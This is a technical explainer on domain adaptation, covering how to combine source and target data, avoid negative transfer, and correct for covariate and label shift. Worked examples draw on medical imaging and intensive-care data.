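The best weight is $\omega = n/(n+400)$, which gives an excess error of $20/(n+400)$. At $n = 400$ the weight is one half and the error is 0.025, half that of either model alone. For any $n$, including the source model reduces the error by exactly as much as adding 400 target labels would.

With this ideal weight, the blend always beats both models, but the gain is small when one model is much better than the other. With 10,000 target labels, for example, blending reduces the excess error by only about 4%.

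### Estimating the weight from the same labels

The ideal weight depends on the source model's error, which is 0.05. The builders don't know this value, but they can estimate it by comparing the two models' predictions. The mean squared difference between the predictions is, on average, $0.05 + 20/n$, so they can subtract $20/n$ to estimate the error. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.08 with 100 labels, which is larger than the error itself, and about 0.012 with 1,600 labels.

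Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, worked on this problem because of two panels of consumers at Google. One was a small random sample of people paid to share their viewing data, and the other was a potentially much larger group who had volunteered. One of the methods they consider is James–Stein shrinkage, which sets the weight on the target model to

$$\hat\omega = 1 - \frac{(d-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_T(x_i)-f_S(x_i)\big)^2}$$

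where $d$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the target and source models. The further apart their predictions are, the less the blend relies on the source. In the worked example, with the noise variance known, the expected excess errors are:

| Target labels | Source model | Target model | Ideal blend | Blend with estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
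| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.0104 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.00192 | 0.00194 |

With 400 labels, having to estimate the weight reduces performance only a little. With 100, the estimated blend performs slightly worse than the source model alone. Setting negative weights to zero helps, but not quite enough for the blend to match the source model.

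James–Stein shrinkage guarantees that the blend beats the target model on average, however wrong the source is, as long as there are at least three coefficients. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method, which needs at least five. Neither guarantee covers the estimation of a single mean, and when Chen and colleagues simulated that case, ignoring the large sample worked best if its bias was large.

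### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when adding source data makes the target model worse. *Divide-and-shrink* (Wang and Lin, 2026) calls a method safe if it avoids negative transfer on average, meaning that its expected squared error never exceeds that of a model fitted to the target data alone.

Wang and Lin show that it is not safe to test whether the source and target differ and use the source only if the test finds no difference. In the worked example with 400 labels, a test at the usual 5% level misses the difference about 22% of the time. If the builders use the source model in those cases and the target model in the rest, their expected excess error is about 0.052, slightly worse than always using either model. This is because they tend to use the target model when noise has pushed it far from the source model, which is when the target model is least accurate.

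Wang and Lin also find that choosing the weights to minimise an estimate of the error can be unsafe, because in their more general problem the weights chosen this way are very unstable. Their own estimator shrinks the weights to stabilise them, and they prove that it is safe whatever the difference between populations. It needs only summary statistics from the source, which is useful if the first three hospitals can't share patient records. A safe method can still do worse than the source model alone, as the James–Stein blend did with 100 labels.

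### Weighting source and target errors in training

Averaging coefficients only makes sense for models of the same simple form. A more general approach is to train one model on both datasets and decide how much each should count. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, minimise

$$\alpha\,\hat{R}_T(f) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{R}_S(f)$$

where $\hat R_T$ and $\hat R_S$ are the model's average errors on the labelled target and source examples. Setting $\alpha = 1$ uses only the target, and $\alpha = 0$ uses only the source. Pooled training sets $\alpha$ to the target's share of the examples, so 100 target X-rays among 10,000 get a total weight of just 1%.

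To choose $\alpha$, they derive an upper bound on the target error. Without its constants, the part that depends on $\alpha$ is

$$2\sqrt{d\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}\right)} + 2(1-\alpha)A$$

Here $m_T$ and $m_S$ are the numbers of target and source labels, and $d$ measures the complexity of the model (for a linear classifier, the number of features plus one). $A$ measures the mismatch between the domains. It combines how different the two sets of inputs are, as measured with this type of model, and the lowest total error a single model can achieve on both domains.

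The first term is the cost of learning from limited data, and the second is the cost of relying on the source. If source data are unlimited, the expression reduces to $2\alpha\sqrt{d/m_T} + 2(1-\alpha)A$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 1$ when

$$m_T \ge \frac{d}{A^2}$$

With at least this many target labels, the bound is lowest when the source data is ignored, however much of it there is. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, with $d = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, the threshold is about 3,130 target labels. With fewer target labels, ignoring the source data can still give the lowest bound if there are too few source examples to make up for the bias they add.

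This threshold minimises an upper bound on the error, not the error itself. In the linear example, a small weight on the source always helped, because the error from its bias grew with the square of the weight. In the bound, the bias term grows in direct proportion to the weight, so once there is enough target data, the bound is lowest when the source is dropped altogether. The builders also cannot calculate $A$ from unlabelled images alone, because it includes the best single model's error on the target.

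Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea by training linear classifiers to separate positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of other products, such as books and kitchenware. As they varied $\alpha$, test error fell and then rose, and the value that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error. The best $\alpha$ was higher when there were more target labels. Only the shape of the bound was useful, since for books and DVDs the mismatch term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. In practice, builders can choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation on the target examples.

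### Three regimes in intensive care

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, measured how the best option changes with the amount of target data. They combined nine databases from intensive-care units in the United States, Europe and China, covering about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. Their models predicted four outcomes: circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, blood lactate level 4 hours ahead, and creatinine level (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead.

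The six core databases came from Amsterdam, Salzburg, Switzerland, a Boston hospital (two databases from different periods) and a collection of 207 American hospitals. The researchers expected the other three to differ more. These came from a Chicago hospital network with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections.

Each database served in turn as the target. The researchers trained the external model, an ensemble of decision trees, on the other core databases with anchor regression, which penalises average errors that differ between databases. They set aside 15% of the target's patients for testing and drew random groups of 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 and more patients from the rest. For each group, they compared three models: the external model unchanged, the external model refitted to the group, and a model trained on the group alone.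 They repeated the draws 20 times and plotted median performance against group size.

The curves show three regimes:

- With very few target patients, the external model alone is best.
- With more, refitting the external model is best.
- With many, a model trained only on target patients is best.

In the linear example, the ideal blend was always best, so the first and last regimes must come from the limits of real methods. Refitting can leave the external model's values unchanged, so when it does worse than the external model, the likely reason is that its settings were chosen on too few patients. In the last regime, refitting keeps the external trees' rules for sorting patients into groups, while a new model can learn better rules from enough local data.

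The crossing points varied widely. For five of the core databases (all but Salzburg), a model trained on local data alone needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unchanged external model. The external data stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. At the children's hospital, a local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external model at predicting lactate or creatinine. Its patients' typical creatinine level was little more than half that in the core databases, so a model trained mostly on adults was a poor starting point.

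Some of the higher crossing points are extrapolations, because the researchers extended the curves beyond the number of patients available. Amsterdam, for instance, has fewer than 9,000 patients for the creatinine task. The crossing points are also measured in patients, not labels. Each patient provides many observations, and a computer derives the labels from later measurements in the record, whereas every X-ray needs a diagnosis. The builders' own crossing points may therefore fall in a different range.

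They can draw the same curves for the fourth hospital, though. With 400 labelled X-rays, they could set some aside for testing, train on 50, 100 and 200 of the others, and see which approach is best at each size and how fast each improves. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted power-law curves to performance on chest X-rays and found that the slope from 50 labelled cases accurately predicted the level at which performance would stop improving. If that level is too low for clinical use, labelling more X-rays for the same model is probably a waste of money.

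### What more external data can add

Builders who cannot get more local labels can add data from more hospitals. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) presents ICareFM, a neural network trained on 650,000 intensive-care stays. According to Londschien and colleagues, the work established a square-root scaling law, in which quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If 100,000 external patients are as useful as 2,000 local ones, then 400,000 are as useful as about 4,000. ICareFM performed as well at new hospitals as a local model trained on several thousand patients, much like the external tree models.

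In the linear example, more source data could not reduce the error of 0.05. Adding data from more varied hospitals can reduce error, presumably because some of those hospitals resemble the target more closely. A larger model may also delay the point at which external data stop helping. In a talk abstract (CAIM, 2026), Moritz Fuchs reported that an adapted version of ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays at a hospital in Stuttgart. The external tree models had stopped being useful at 10,000 to 50,000 patients. The Stuttgart result comes from one hospital and a different model, so it does not show how far the limit moves in general.

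### Choosing between candidate models with a few labels

A few target labels may be enough to choose between models, even if they are too few to train one. Suppose the builders have trained several candidates on data from the first three hospitals. One uses the whole image, another ignores everything outside the lungs, and a third also ignores overall brightness. Each would be best under a different kind of shift, and the builders can't tell from the source data which shift the fourth hospital has.

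In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this choice for linear regression. Their candidate models use different subsets of the features. Some subsets are invariant, meaning they have the same relation to the label in the source and the target. Causal knowledge can narrow down which subsets might be invariant, but often leaves several possibilities.

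Let $\Delta$ be the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next best, and $M$ the number of candidates. With plenty of source data and a best candidate that is itself accurate, $n$ target labels are enough to match its performance if

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{n}$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest average error on the target labels may require a gap of about $\sqrt{\log M / n}$, which is much larger. For a gap of 0.1, and with the constants ignored, the two conditions give:

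| Candidates | Labels needed by Kostin and colleagues' method | Labels needed by simple selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 69 |
| 8 | 21 | 208 |
| 512 | 62 | 624 |

Only the ratios between the numbers in this table are meaningful. Going from 2 candidates to 512 multiplies the labels needed by nine. Halving the gap doubles the labels needed for the better method and quadruples them for simple selection.

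The method splits the target labels in half. It uses the first half to train a target-only model, and discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates remain, it returns the target-only model, which protects against negative transfer. Otherwise, it uses the second half to form a weighted mix of the remaining candidates, discards those too far from the mix, and repeats this until no more are discarded. Mixing helps because when two candidates disagree strongly, averaging their predictions gives a lower squared error than the two have on average. When they barely disagree, choosing the wrong one adds little error.

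Kostin and colleagues also prove that, even with two candidates and unlimited source data, no method can reliably get close to the better candidate's error if $n$ is below some constant divided by $\Delta$. There are then too few labels to tell reliably which candidate is better, so knowing that one of them is good doesn't help.

A small example shows when this matters. A disease has two causes and two symptoms, and a model predicts its severity from some or all of them. In the target, both causes and one symptom have shifted by an amount $t$. The other symptom has the same relation to the disease as before. The target errors are:

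| Features used | Target error |
|---|---|
| Causes only | $1$ |
| Causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The model with all four features is best if the shift is below about 1.2, and the model with the stable symptom is best above that. Large shifts are easy to handle, because the gap grows with $t^2$ and a few labels are enough to identify the bad models. Medium shifts are the hardest. In simulations with eight candidate models, four target labels were too few to eliminate the bad ones at medium shifts, and the method did worse than the stable model. With eight labels, its error was much lower.

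Labels are therefore most useful for choosing between models when the candidates' errors on the target differ widely. The theory covers only linear regression with squared error, and it requires somewhat more labels than features. For a pneumonia classifier, it suggests how the number of labels should grow with the number of candidates, but not how many to collect.

### Recalibration, refitting and fine-tuning

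After choosing a source model, the builders can decide how much of it to adapt. Changing more of it lets them correct more kinds of mismatch, but they need more labels to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the labelled sample).

Recalibration changes only how the model's scores translate into probabilities. A common form replaces the predicted probability $p$ with $p'$, where

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

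and the builders fit $a$ and $b$ to the target labels. With $a = 1$, a positive $b$ raises every patient's probability. As long as $a$ is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot help if the model ranks healthy patients above sick ones.

Even two parameters can overfit a small sample. If 100 labelled X-rays include ten with pneumonia, the standard error of $b$ alone is at least 0.33. A patient whose true risk is 10% could easily receive a probability between about 5% and 18%. Flexible versions that fit a separate correction for each range of scores have even fewer cases per correction. If the builders know the hospital's pneumonia rate from another source and label shift is the only problem, they can avoid this error by correcting for the rate directly.

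Refitting changes the model's parameters but keeps them close to the source values. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \beta - \hat\beta_S\rVert^2$$

over the target examples, where $\hat\beta_S$ holds the source model's coefficients. This $\alpha$ works in the opposite direction to that of Ben-David and colleagues: a large value keeps the model near the source, and zero ignores the source.

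For decision trees, Londschien and colleagues keep each tree's questions and update only the values at its ends, called leaves. Each leaf's new value is a weighted average of the old one and one fitted to the target patients who reach that leaf. A leaf that no target patient reaches keeps its old value. With 1,000 trees of up to eight leaves each, the model can have thousands of values to update, and if only one or two patients reach a leaf, its new value will fit them closely unless the old value has a high weight. They choose this weight by five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on four fifths of the target patients and testing it on the rest, so with 25 patients each test uses only five.

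Fine-tuning continues training a neural network on target examples, usually in small steps, and may change all of its parameters. The number and size of the steps determine how far the network moves from the source model. Because a large network can memorise a few hundred X-rays, builders typically stop when its error on held-out target images begins to rise, or train only its last layers. Stopping early does not prevent the network from learning a coincidental pattern that the held-out images share. If most of the labelled pneumonia cases came from one portable scanner, for example, the network can learn to recognise that scanner, and its error on the held-out images will be misleadingly low. Fine-tuning can also make the network less accurate at the first three hospitals, so the builders may need to keep both versions.

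The benefit of a pretrained network usually shrinks as local data grow. *nnFoundation* (2026) compares a fine-tuned network for outlining structures in 3D medical scans with one trained from scratch, using Dice overlap, a score that is 1 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly. With 10% of the local training data, the fine-tuned network averaged 0.637 and the other 0.595 over 25 datasets. With 20%, the averages were 0.725 and 0.707 over 26 datasets, so the lead shrank by more than half. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports a similar pattern for predicting deaths in intensive care. Models fine-tuned on a new database beat those trained from scratch, particularly with fewer than 5,000 examples.

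The starting model matters too. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) compares networks pretrained separately on health records from Stanford, the SickKids children's hospital, and the MIMIC database from Boston. The Stanford network adapted better to MIMIC than the SickKids network did, and better to SickKids than the MIMIC network did. Builders who can obtain several pretrained models should therefore try more than one.

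Whichever method they use, the builders need to set aside some labelled X-rays for testing and not use them to train the model or choose its settings. If they hold back 100 of their 400, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, as in the earlier audit. That is small enough to detect a failed adaptation but too large to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

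## When only unlabelled data from the target are available

Suppose the fourth hospital sends thousands of X-rays but no diagnoses. To adapt the model, the builders must assume something about how images and diagnoses are related there. Reweighting assumes covariate shift, and the confusion-matrix correction assumes label shift. Feature alignment and self-training depend on assumptions that are harder to state and check.

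### Reweighting for covariate shift

If $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both domains, the source data differ from the target data only in their proportions. The builders can correct the proportions by giving each source example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The average weighted loss on source data then has the target risk as its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)] = \sum_{x,y} \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,P_S(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y) = R_T(f)$$

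For example, a model detects pedestrians in images from street cameras. Most of its training images show daytime scenes, but a new camera will record mostly at night:

| | Share of source images | Share of target images | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 4% |
| Night | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 20% |

The model's error on the source images is 7.2%. The weighted estimate for the new camera is $0.3 \times 4\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 15.2\%$. The builders need no labels from the new camera to calculate this, but they have to assume that its night images are as hard for the model as the source night images.

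The estimate is also noisier than an unweighted one from the same number of images, because relatively few night images receive most of the total weight. A common approximation divides the number of images by the average squared weight, which is about 2.56 here, so 1,000 source images give roughly the precision of 390 unweighted ones. If only 2% of the source images showed night scenes, each night image would need a weight of 35, and the 1,000 images would be equivalent to about 41. If the source had no night images, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

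Real images don't come sorted into two groups, so the builders have to estimate the weights. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use a domain classifier, like the one that detects shift. If it outputs the probability that an image comes from the target, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

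where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target images it was trained on. With 1,000 images from each domain, 200 source images and 700 target images show night scenes. A good domain classifier therefore gives a night image a probability of 7/9 of coming from the target, and the weight is again 3.5.

This method fails if the domain classifier can separate the domains perfectly, as it could if the fourth hospital printed its name on every X-ray, because the source images then all get weights near zero. Kaichao You and colleagues consider such a lack of overlap highly likely with images and text, so they calculate the weights from a network's learned features instead of the raw inputs.

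The builders can use the same weights in training. These may make little difference to a flexible model that can learn both day and night scenes well, but a simpler model has to compromise between the two, and the weights make it favour night scenes more.

Reweighting the source examples can help or do great harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with two nearly identical cases. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier answers "positive" below some threshold and "negative" above it. The source inputs are spread evenly, and all are positive except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the source inputs. Reweighting uses only the source examples in that top tenth, which are all positive, so it moves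 the threshold to 1.

Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target inputs are positive, as they are in the source, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are negative. Covariate shift holds only in the first case, and the builders cannot tell which case they are in because they would see the same data in both.

### Correcting for label shift

If label shift is the only difference at the fourth hospital, the builders can estimate its pneumonia rate from the model's predictions, even though some of them are wrong.

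They start with the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each answer for each true class. On held-out source images, suppose it flags 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If a share $p$ of the fourth hospital's patients have pneumonia, the model should flag

$$0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7\,p$$

of its X-rays. If it flags 24%, then $p$ is 20%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With more classes, the builders solve one equation per class:

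$$P_T(\hat y = i) = \sum_j P_S(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\;P_T(y = j)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer. The left side comes from unlabelled target images, and the confusion matrix comes from labelled source images.

Once the builders know the new class frequencies, they can retrain with class weights or just adjust the model's probabilities. If the pneumonia rate rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of pneumonia rise from 1:9 to 1:4, so the builders multiply every patient's predicted odds by 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% then becomes about 49%.

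The calculation works best with an accurate model. With 1,000 target images, the margin of error on the 20% is about 4 percentage points. With a weaker model that flags 50% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, the margin is about 15 points, because the flagged share hardly changes with $p$. If the model flags both groups equally often, its predictions contain no information about $p$. Errors in the confusion matrix add uncertainty.

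A change in the images can also look like a change in class frequencies. Suppose the pneumonia rate at the fourth hospital is still 10%, but its scanner raises the model's false alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The model flags 21.5% of the X-rays, and the correction wrongly puts the pneumonia rate at about 16%. The builders would notice a problem only if the correction gave an impossible answer, such as the negative rate implied by a flagged share of 8%.

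This correction and reweighting can give very different estimates. In the earlier example of the white patch, this correction would put the pneumonia rate at 50% and reweighting would put it at about 26%. To choose between them, the builders need outside knowledge of why the images changed.

### What limits the target error

Ben-David and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error that doesn't require covariate shift or label shift. Leaving out the error from finite samples, it is

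$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares only the inputs. Any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree at some rate in each domain, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve. The mismatch $A$ in the bound for labelled target data is $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$.

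To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier whose source and target errors add up to $\lambda$. On the target, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

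The builders can use source labels to measure the source error and unlabelled images to estimate the divergence. But $\lambda$, like $A$, includes an error on the target, so they can't calculate it without target labels. If the source error is 5% and half the divergence is 10%, they know the target error is at most 15% plus $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ could be 2% or 80%. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) collects many later bounds, most of which also contain a term that can't be determined from unlabelled data.

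Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs both a small $\lambda$ and a small divergence, even if covariate shift holds. In their construction, source and target inputs alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers. The source inputs are all labelled negative, and the target inputs are either all positive or all negative. Covariate shift holds either way, because no input occurs in both domains. A threshold classifier can barely separate the two sets of inputs, so the divergence is tiny.

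For any classifier, the target errors under the two possible labellings add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. For any algorithm and any amount of data, some labelling of the target therefore leads to an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. A similar construction covers the case where $\lambda$ is small but the divergence is large. If both are small, the bound guarantees a low target error even for a model trained on source data alone, and assuming covariate shift does not improve the guarantee.

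These are worst cases, and diagnoses don't alternate from one input to the next. The covariate shift assumption becomes useful if similar inputs tend to have the same label and the source covers every region where target inputs fall. Redko and colleagues describe a proof that, under these conditions, copying the label of the nearest source example gives a low target error once there are enough source examples. However, the guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. With ten features, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of source examples by $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

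Another result in their survey, by Ben-David and Urner, shows how much a single target label can help. The builders know that the target inputs are either all positive or all negative, so one label would tell them which. Without it, they have to find source examples that match target inputs, and the number of examples they need grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, they need at least about 775,000 examples to get an error below 10% with 90% confidence, even though the domains overlap well and the divergence is zero.

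Unlabelled target inputs can also be essential. Suppose the source inputs are −1, 0 and 1, equally often, and 0 is labelled negative while the other two are labelled positive. A classifier with a single threshold can't get all three right. If the target contains only 0 and 1, the threshold should go between them, and if the target contains only −1 and 0, it should go between those. A few unlabelled target inputs reveal which case applies, which no amount of source data can do.

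### Aligning features

The bound suggests training a network whose features make the two domains look alike. The source error and the divergence are then both small, and the hope is that $\lambda$ is small too. The network minimises

$$L_{\text{label}}(\text{source}) + \mu\,L_{\text{align}}(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the alignment.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train a feature extractor against a domain classifier. At each training step, the feature extractor turns a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images into features. A label classifier learns to predict the diagnoses of the source images, while the domain classifier learns to tell which domain each image came from. The feature extractor receives the domain classifier's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns features that make the domains harder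 to tell apart. If training succeeds, the domain classifier ends up close to guessing.

Moment matching needs no second classifier. It directly minimises a distance between the two sets of features, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(z^S_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(z^T_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $z^S_i$ and $z^T_j$ are the features of source and target images. If $\phi(z) = z$, this compares only the averages. Adding squares and products to $\phi$ makes it also compare variances and correlations. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, compares the whole distributions without computing $\phi$ explicitly.

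Both methods assume that images with the same features have the same diagnosis in both domains, but nothing in the objective enforces this. Suppose half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia. A network could give sick patients at the source hospitals the same features as healthy patients at the fourth, and vice versa. The features would match perfectly and the source error would be zero, but every prediction at the fourth hospital would be wrong. The bound still holds, because $\lambda$ rises to 1 in the new feature space.

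A complete swap is unlikely if the network starts from features that already group similar images. Smaller mismatches happen more easily, and the training loss doesn't show them either.

Similar features are also worthless if they discard what the model needs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, trained a model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features, measuring the distance between the domains on a scale from 0 to 2:

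| Features | Distance between domains | Training loss on source | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The random projection brought the domains much closer together but more than doubled the error. (One sentence in the paper states that its error was lower than that of the original features, which contradicts the table.) Structural correspondence learning, which describes each word by how it occurs alongside features common to both domains, brought the domains equally close while keeping more of the useful information. The random projection's high training loss revealed the problem here, but $\lambda$ can rise without any sign in the source data.

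### Why alignment fails when class frequencies differ

Suppose 50% of the source patients have pneumonia but only 10% of the target patients do. If the distribution of features is identical in both domains, the classifier predicts pneumonia for the same share $q$ of patients in each.

Suppose half the source examples are positive but only 10% of the target examples are, and alignment makes the classifier predict positive for the same fraction $q$ of both. The error in each domain is at least the gap between the predicted and true fractions of positives, which is $|0.5 - q|$ on the source and $|0.1 - q|$ on the target. The two errors therefore add up to at least 0.4 for any $q$. Training pushes the source error towards zero, which pushes $q$ towards 0.5 and the target error to 40% or more, even though a classifier trained without alignment might have been right in both domains.

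Partial alignment lowers the minimum sum of the errors. If the features still differ by a total variation distance of 0.1, that minimum falls to 0.3. It rises as the builders align the features more closely.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind and shows that it still holds when the source and target have separate feature extractors. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that the bound applies to every algorithm, and calls methods that combine invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

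The damage can appear late in training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes experiments in which networks were adapted from one set of digit images to another. Target accuracy rose quickly and then fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. The fall was larger when class frequencies differed more between the two sets. Builders without target labels would see only the improvement on the source.

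One remedy is to match the class frequencies before aligning the features. In the example, source patients with pneumonia would get a weight of 0.2 and the rest a weight of 1.8, so that pneumonia makes up 10% of the weighted source data. This requires the target's pneumonia rate, which the builders could ask the hospital for or estimate with the confusion matrix. That estimate is only reliable if each class looks the same in both domains, but builders usually align features because the classes look different.

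### Self-training

Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels. Developers train the model on the source data, run it on the target images, and keep the predictions it is most confident about. They add those images to the training set with the predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, and train again. They may repeat the process.

Training the model on its own confident predictions works if most of them are right and similar images have the same diagnosis. The model can then use its correct answers on easy target images to learn to classify similar but harder ones. The method fails if the model is confidently wrong. With a 95% confidence threshold, about 25 of 500 labels should be wrong, but only if the model's probabilities are reliable on the target. If only 80% of its confident predictions there are right, 100 of the 500 labels are wrong.

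Those errors are also unlikely to be random. If the fourth hospital's scanner leaves a mark that the model mistakes for pneumonia, the pseudo-labels will repeat the mistake on every image with the mark, and the next round of training will reinforce it. The model's confidence rises whether the pseudo-labels are right or wrong, so higher confidence isn't evidence that self-training has worked.

### How much adaptation helps pretrained models

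Most builders now start from a network pretrained on a large and varied dataset, and this can matter more than the adaptation method. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, review studies of this question. In one, the best pretrained models without adaptation beat the best adaptation methods. Older adaptation methods did better than newer ones once they used a modern pretrained network, though no method was consistently best and some made performance worse. In another study, which adapted from synthetic to real images without pretraining, no adaptation method beat training on the source data alone.

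Diniz and colleagues also collected published results on Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles. Across its 12 source-target pairs, adaptation methods averaged about 68% accuracy with the pretrained network ResNet-50 and about 88% with the newer Swin-Base. The two averages cover different sets of methods, so the choice of network may not explain the whole difference.

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested adaptation on top of frozen language models. They trained a small network on the models' outputs to tell positive from negative restaurant and product reviews, then tested it on film reviews and financial news. Their measure, macro F1, averages a score for each class that is high only if the model finds most examples of the class and is usually right when it predicts it. On financial news, the scores were:

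| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

The Qwen3 models are general-purpose, whereas FinBERT had already been trained on financial text. Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the pretrained model doesn't already cover the target, but that DANN can destroy useful structure when the model does.

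The evidence for this is weak. The financial test set has only 93 examples, so FinBERT's drop from 0.902 to 0.796 corresponds to about ten of them. Most scores come from a single training run. The 8B model had three runs per method, and the standard deviation between them was as high as 0.118, which is more than FinBERT's drop. DANN combined with MMD also left FinBERT almost unchanged, at 0.891.

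The smallest model's rise from 0.309 to 0.637 looks large partly because the unadapted model could barely tell the classes apart. About 61% of the test examples are positive, so always answering "positive" would score about 0.38, and tossing a coin about 0.49. The contrastive loss, which groups training texts of the same class together and uses only source labels, raised the model's score to 0.549. Much of the improvement may therefore have been possible without any target data.

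The order of training mattered even more. When Tran and colleagues used all three losses on the 8B model and adapted it to film reviews before financial news, it scored 0.944. When they adapted it directly to financial news, it scored 0.428, and they don't know why the score was lower.

Adaptation barely improved results on the film-review test, which is larger, with 872 examples. No method beat the unadapted model by more than 0.003 for any of the four language models, and the largest loss was 0.028. Film reviews resemble product reviews, so there was little to correct. In both tests the unlabelled target data were the test examples themselves, so performance on new texts could be lower.

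### Choosing an adapted model without target labels

Even if one of the adapted models is good, the builders have to find it. They need to choose an algorithm, how strongly to apply it and when to stop training, without target labels for comparing the results.

You et al. describe how researchers have chosen models in this setting. Some choose the model with the lowest source error, which is a poor guide to error on a distant target. Some use labelled target data, which unsupervised adaptation is supposed to do without. Others report fixed settings without explaining how they chose them, and You et al. suspect that these researchers tuned them with target labels on a related task. Published results may therefore be better than builders can expect in practice.

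Deep Embedded Validation (DEV) estimates each model's target error by weighting held-out source examples based on the model's features. It reduces noise by using the fact that the weights should average 1. In the street-camera example, suppose 1,000 sampled source images happen to include 220 night images instead of 200. The average weight is then 1.06, and the estimated error is 16.6%. Because the average weight is above 1, DEV lowers the estimate, in this case back to 15.2%.

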